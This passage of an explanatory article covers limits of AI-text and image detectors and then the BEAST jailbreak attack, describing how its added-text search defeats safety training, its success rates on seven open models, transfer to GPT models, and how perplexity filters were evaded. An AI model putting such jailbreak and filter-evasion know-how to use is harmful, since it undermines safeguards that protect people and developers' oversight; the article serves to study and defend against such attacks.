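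If 10% of students write like this, the average false positive rate is at least 7.5%, even if the detector never flags anyone else. At a university with 10,000 students who each submit one honest essay, that makes about 750 false accusations. The university could instead require that no student face a risk of false accusation above 1%. But if even one student's writing is within 0.05 of AI text, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

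By the same reasoning, a detector's average false positive rate for a group, such as second-language writers, must be at least its detection rate minus the total variation distance between that group's combined writing and AI text. The overlap between human and AI text also depends on the assignment. Garland expects more overlap in a 500-word summary of a set article than in a personal reflection.

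The arithmetic is correct, but Garland chose the 10% and the 0.05 for illustration and acknowledges that nobody has measured either. Garland cites the 2023 experiment on essays by non-native writers to support figures in this range. This support is weak because the detectors of that time may have missed differences that a better one would find.

More recent error rates suggest a smaller overlap. If a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of students, then by Garland's formula no more than about 1.1% of the students can be within 0.05 of AI text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel found false positive rates of about 1% among master's applicants. Those applicants may not be typical of students elsewhere, though, and disguised AI text could be closer to human writing.

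Whatever the exact figures, Garland advises measuring false positives separately for different groups and types of assignment, and never using a detector's score as the only evidence of misconduct. Drafts, oral examinations and earlier work by the same student provide information that a single essay lacks.

### AI-generated images

Sadasivan also worked with Mehrdad Saberi and others on *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023), which examines similar limits for images. A subtle watermark changes an image only slightly. The researchers showed that diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it up with a generative model, can remove such watermarks, and they backed this with a mathematical guarantee. Afterwards, marked and unmarked images are so similar that a detector must either miss many of the marked ones or wrongly flag many of the others, as with overlapping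 texts.

The guarantee does not cover strong watermarks, which alter the image more. Against these, the researchers used a different attack, which trains a substitute for the real detector and looks for changes that fool it. They also found that deepfake classifiers, which look for signs of AI generation without any watermark, face a trade-off between reliability on ordinary images and robustness to attack.

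Their conclusion about image watermarks was less pessimistic than the 2023 claim about text. They called designing a robust one a challenging but "not necessarily impossible task". Such a watermark would have to change the image substantially, resist simple classifiers that learn to recognise it, and withstand forgers who copy the noise from a marked image onto another picture.

Defences can also help image detectors that do not use watermarks. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) tested four of them on 1,500 images, half real and half AI-generated, against five attacks that did not need access to a detector's inner workings. A simple defence made the detectors significantly more robust to the strongest of the attacks.

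## What did the BEAST attack show about language model safeguards?

BEAST showed that anyone with one good graphics processor could get past the safety training of some small open models in about a minute per request. It rarely worked on LLaMA-2, a model with more careful safety training, and in later independent comparisons it was one of the weaker attacks. Some of the leading systems of 2026 are much harder to break, but others can still be broken for a few hundred dollars.

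### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to continue almost any text, including a request for help with fraud. Developers then train it to refuse such requests. According to Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, this training makes a model safe in ordinary use but does not yet protect it from jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get around the training.

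People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the work with GCG, an attack that adds text to a harmful request to make the model comply. GCG uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output. But words can't change by small amounts, so GCG can only use gradients to pick replacements that might help, and then has to try many of them on the model. This takes a lot of time and memory, and the resulting text is usually gibberish.

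BEAST also adds text to the request, but it needs no gradients. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attack searches for this text using the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, which keeps the text closer to normal language. The attacker can choose a quick search or a longer one that succeeds more often but produces less readable text. On Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, a 10-second search succeeded for 66% of requests and a search of about two and a half minutes for 98%. The 2025 paraphrasing attack on AI-text detectors builds on the same kind of search.

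### Results on seven models

Sadasivan and colleagues tested attacks on seven open models, using 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each attack had one or two minutes per request on a single graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. The model then replied five times, and the attack counted as successful if at least one reply contained no stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". The table shows the success rates for BEAST and GCG.

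| Model | No attack | BEAST, 1 min | GCG, 1 min | BEAST, 2 min | GCG, 2 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 58% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 26% | 93% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 72% | 87% | 82% |
| Guanaco-7B | 93% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Falcon-7B | 97% | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Pythia-7B | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0% | 9% | 1% | 12% | 7% |

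The abstract compares BEAST's 89% success rate on Vicuna-7B in one minute with that of a gradient-based attack that took over an hour to reach 70%. That attack was a version of AutoDAN, which also tries to keep its text readable. GCG, another gradient-based attack, was much faster and nearly matched BEAST on Vicuna-7B after two minutes. The first version of the paper did not include GCG's results and gave 46% as the best one-minute result for a rival attack. BEAST's advantage over gradient-based attacks is therefore smaller than the abstract suggests, although it was still large on Vicuna-13B.

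Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia complied with nearly every request before any attack, so they had few safeguards to break. The two Vicuna models refused requests, but Boreiko and colleagues describe Vicuna-13B's safety performance as poor. LLaMA-2 was the hardest to attack, and in the first version of their paper Sadasivan and colleagues called the low success rate on it "a limitation of our jailbreak attack". The published version adds that BEAST worked on LLaMA-2 for almost every request to write fake news, which suggests a gap in the model's safety training on that subject.

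The same added text often worked for more than one request. Text found using ten requests also worked for 84% of 80 new requests on Vicuna-7B and 68% on Vicuna-13B. Text developed on the two Vicuna models sometimes worked on OpenAI's models too. In a test with 25 requests, it succeeded for ten on GPT-3.5-Turbo and three on GPT-4-Turbo.

### False answers and training data

Sadasivan and colleagues also used BEAST to make models answer harmless questions less accurately. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and asked online workers to judge the replies. The share of correct answers fell from 63% to 48% for Vicuna-7B and from 59% to 47% for LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 was almost as vulnerable as Vicuna, although it had resisted most of the jailbreaks. Its training to refuse harmful requests evidently did little to protect its accuracy. The researchers compared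 these results only with replies to the unaltered questions, so adding any stray text might account for part of the drop.

The third use was membership inference, working out whether a given text was in a model's training data. This is a privacy concern because training data can contain personal information. One existing method checks whether the text is unusually predictable to the model. Adding BEAST raised this method's average AUROC across seven models from 0.586 to 0.599, and a related method's from 0.564 to 0.591. But the related method's AUROC fell sharply on LLaMA-2, from 0.697 to 0.583. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the test used only 100 passages, few enough for chance to shift an AUROC by several hundredths.

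### Why speed matters

A developer with one graphics processor can test a model on 10,000 harmful requests in a week if the attack takes one minute per request, but would need more than a year if it took an hour. A fast attack therefore makes it practical to repeat a large test each time the model changes. Sadasivan presented BEAST to Amazon's responsible AI team in April 2024.

Speed also helps with adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to refuse the prompts that worked. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) write in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that producing these prompts takes so much memory and time that it may limit the method's use. They found that training on short texts added to the prompt saves some of that work and also protects against much longer ones. In their experiments on five open models, training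 with GCG on added texts of 20 tokens cut the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30%.

Sadasivan and colleagues used BEAST for adversarial training of Vicuna-7B. Afterwards, only 15% of new BEAST attacks succeeded, or 35% when the training also included ordinary prompts. However, a model can also resist attacks by refusing everything, and the paper's results for ordinary prompts are too inconsistent to show whether this happened.

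Attackers save the same time and money. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that publishing BEAST does minimal direct harm because people already knew that these models could produce harmful content. This is reasonable for the models in their main test, since anyone who wanted a model that would comply with harmful requests could have used Pythia. The argument is less convincing for better-protected models, especially when attack text found on a small model also works on a larger one.

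### Limits of the evidence

Counting an attack as successful if any of five replies lacks a refusal phrase gives a high success rate. A model that complied one time in five would comply at least once in five replies 67% of the time. This success rate is a fair measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but not of how often a single attempt works.

The method also gives the checker five chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counted 5% of harmless replies as harmful, it would report a false success for 23% of prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns of the same problem with AI judges when an attack samples many replies. For Vicuna-7B, at least, the phrase check seems to have worked well. In a sample of 50 attacks, online workers judged 96% successful, close to the automated figure of 98%.

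AI judges can also miss real jailbreaks. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of several judges. The most accurate judge matched the human labels 92% of the time but missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks, and another missed 52%.

BEAST also needs access to the model's word probabilities. Anyone can get these from an open model, but a company can withhold them. Vumetric's *BEAST AI needs just a minute of GPU time* (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that BEAST could technically attack any public model that made its probabilities available, and that OpenAI was planning to release them. Without the probabilities, an attacker has to develop the text on another model, and it may not work on the target.

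A developer can also block prompts that look unnatural. Sadasivan and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of predictability that many AI-text detectors use. The filter rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than every original request, which cut BEAST's one-minute success rate on Vicuna-7B from 89% to 70%. GCG's gibberish is easier to spot. Boreiko and colleagues built a simpler filter that looks for rare pairs of neighbouring words, and it stopped almost all of GCG's usual prompts. But when they changed GCG to avoid such pairs, its average success rate was 24%, compared with 28% without the filter.

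Like AI-text detectors, these filters can make more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Boreiko and colleagues built their filter mainly from English text. It rejected 0.3% of their test requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish.

### Later comparisons

Boreiko and colleagues also ran the most informative independent comparison, testing five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. BEAST had the lowest average success rate, at 10%. PRS, a random-search attack, averaged 89%, GCG averaged 28%, and the other two averaged 22% and 13%. BEAST succeeded for 32% of requests on Vicuna-13B and 3% on LLaMA-2-7B.

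These rates are not directly comparable with the original ones, because Boreiko and colleagues used different requests and an AI judge, and gave every model standing instructions to behave safely. They also let BEAST run for longer than its usual minute, so a lack of time does not explain its low rank. But the attacks used different amounts of computing power, and *Fair ASR* (2026) warns that such differences limit comparisons between attacks. BEAST may still be a good choice for someone who has only a minute, as its developers intended.

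*Claudini* (2026) compared 33 attacks with equal computing budgets, and BEAST came fifth from last. But the task was to make models produce random text, and PRS ranked only two places higher.

Researchers still use BEAST as one test among several. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) includes it in a shared toolkit for testing models, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses it as one of six attacks on adversarially trained models.

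### Safeguards in 2025 and 2026

The original tests measured how well small models' own training resisted the attack. Companies can add other protections, such as separate programs that check requests and replies, which an attacker would also have to get past.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of leading systems since November 2023. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the institute's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests, had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

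Attacks on small models can still be useful against large ones. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, describes jailbreaks found on small open models that transferred directly to leading systems. Sadasivan and colleagues later showed that attackers can also use noise to manipulate models that take in sound in real-world conditions.

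Protection also varies greatly between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. As with watermarks, strong protection at one company does little to stop someone who can switch to another company's model.
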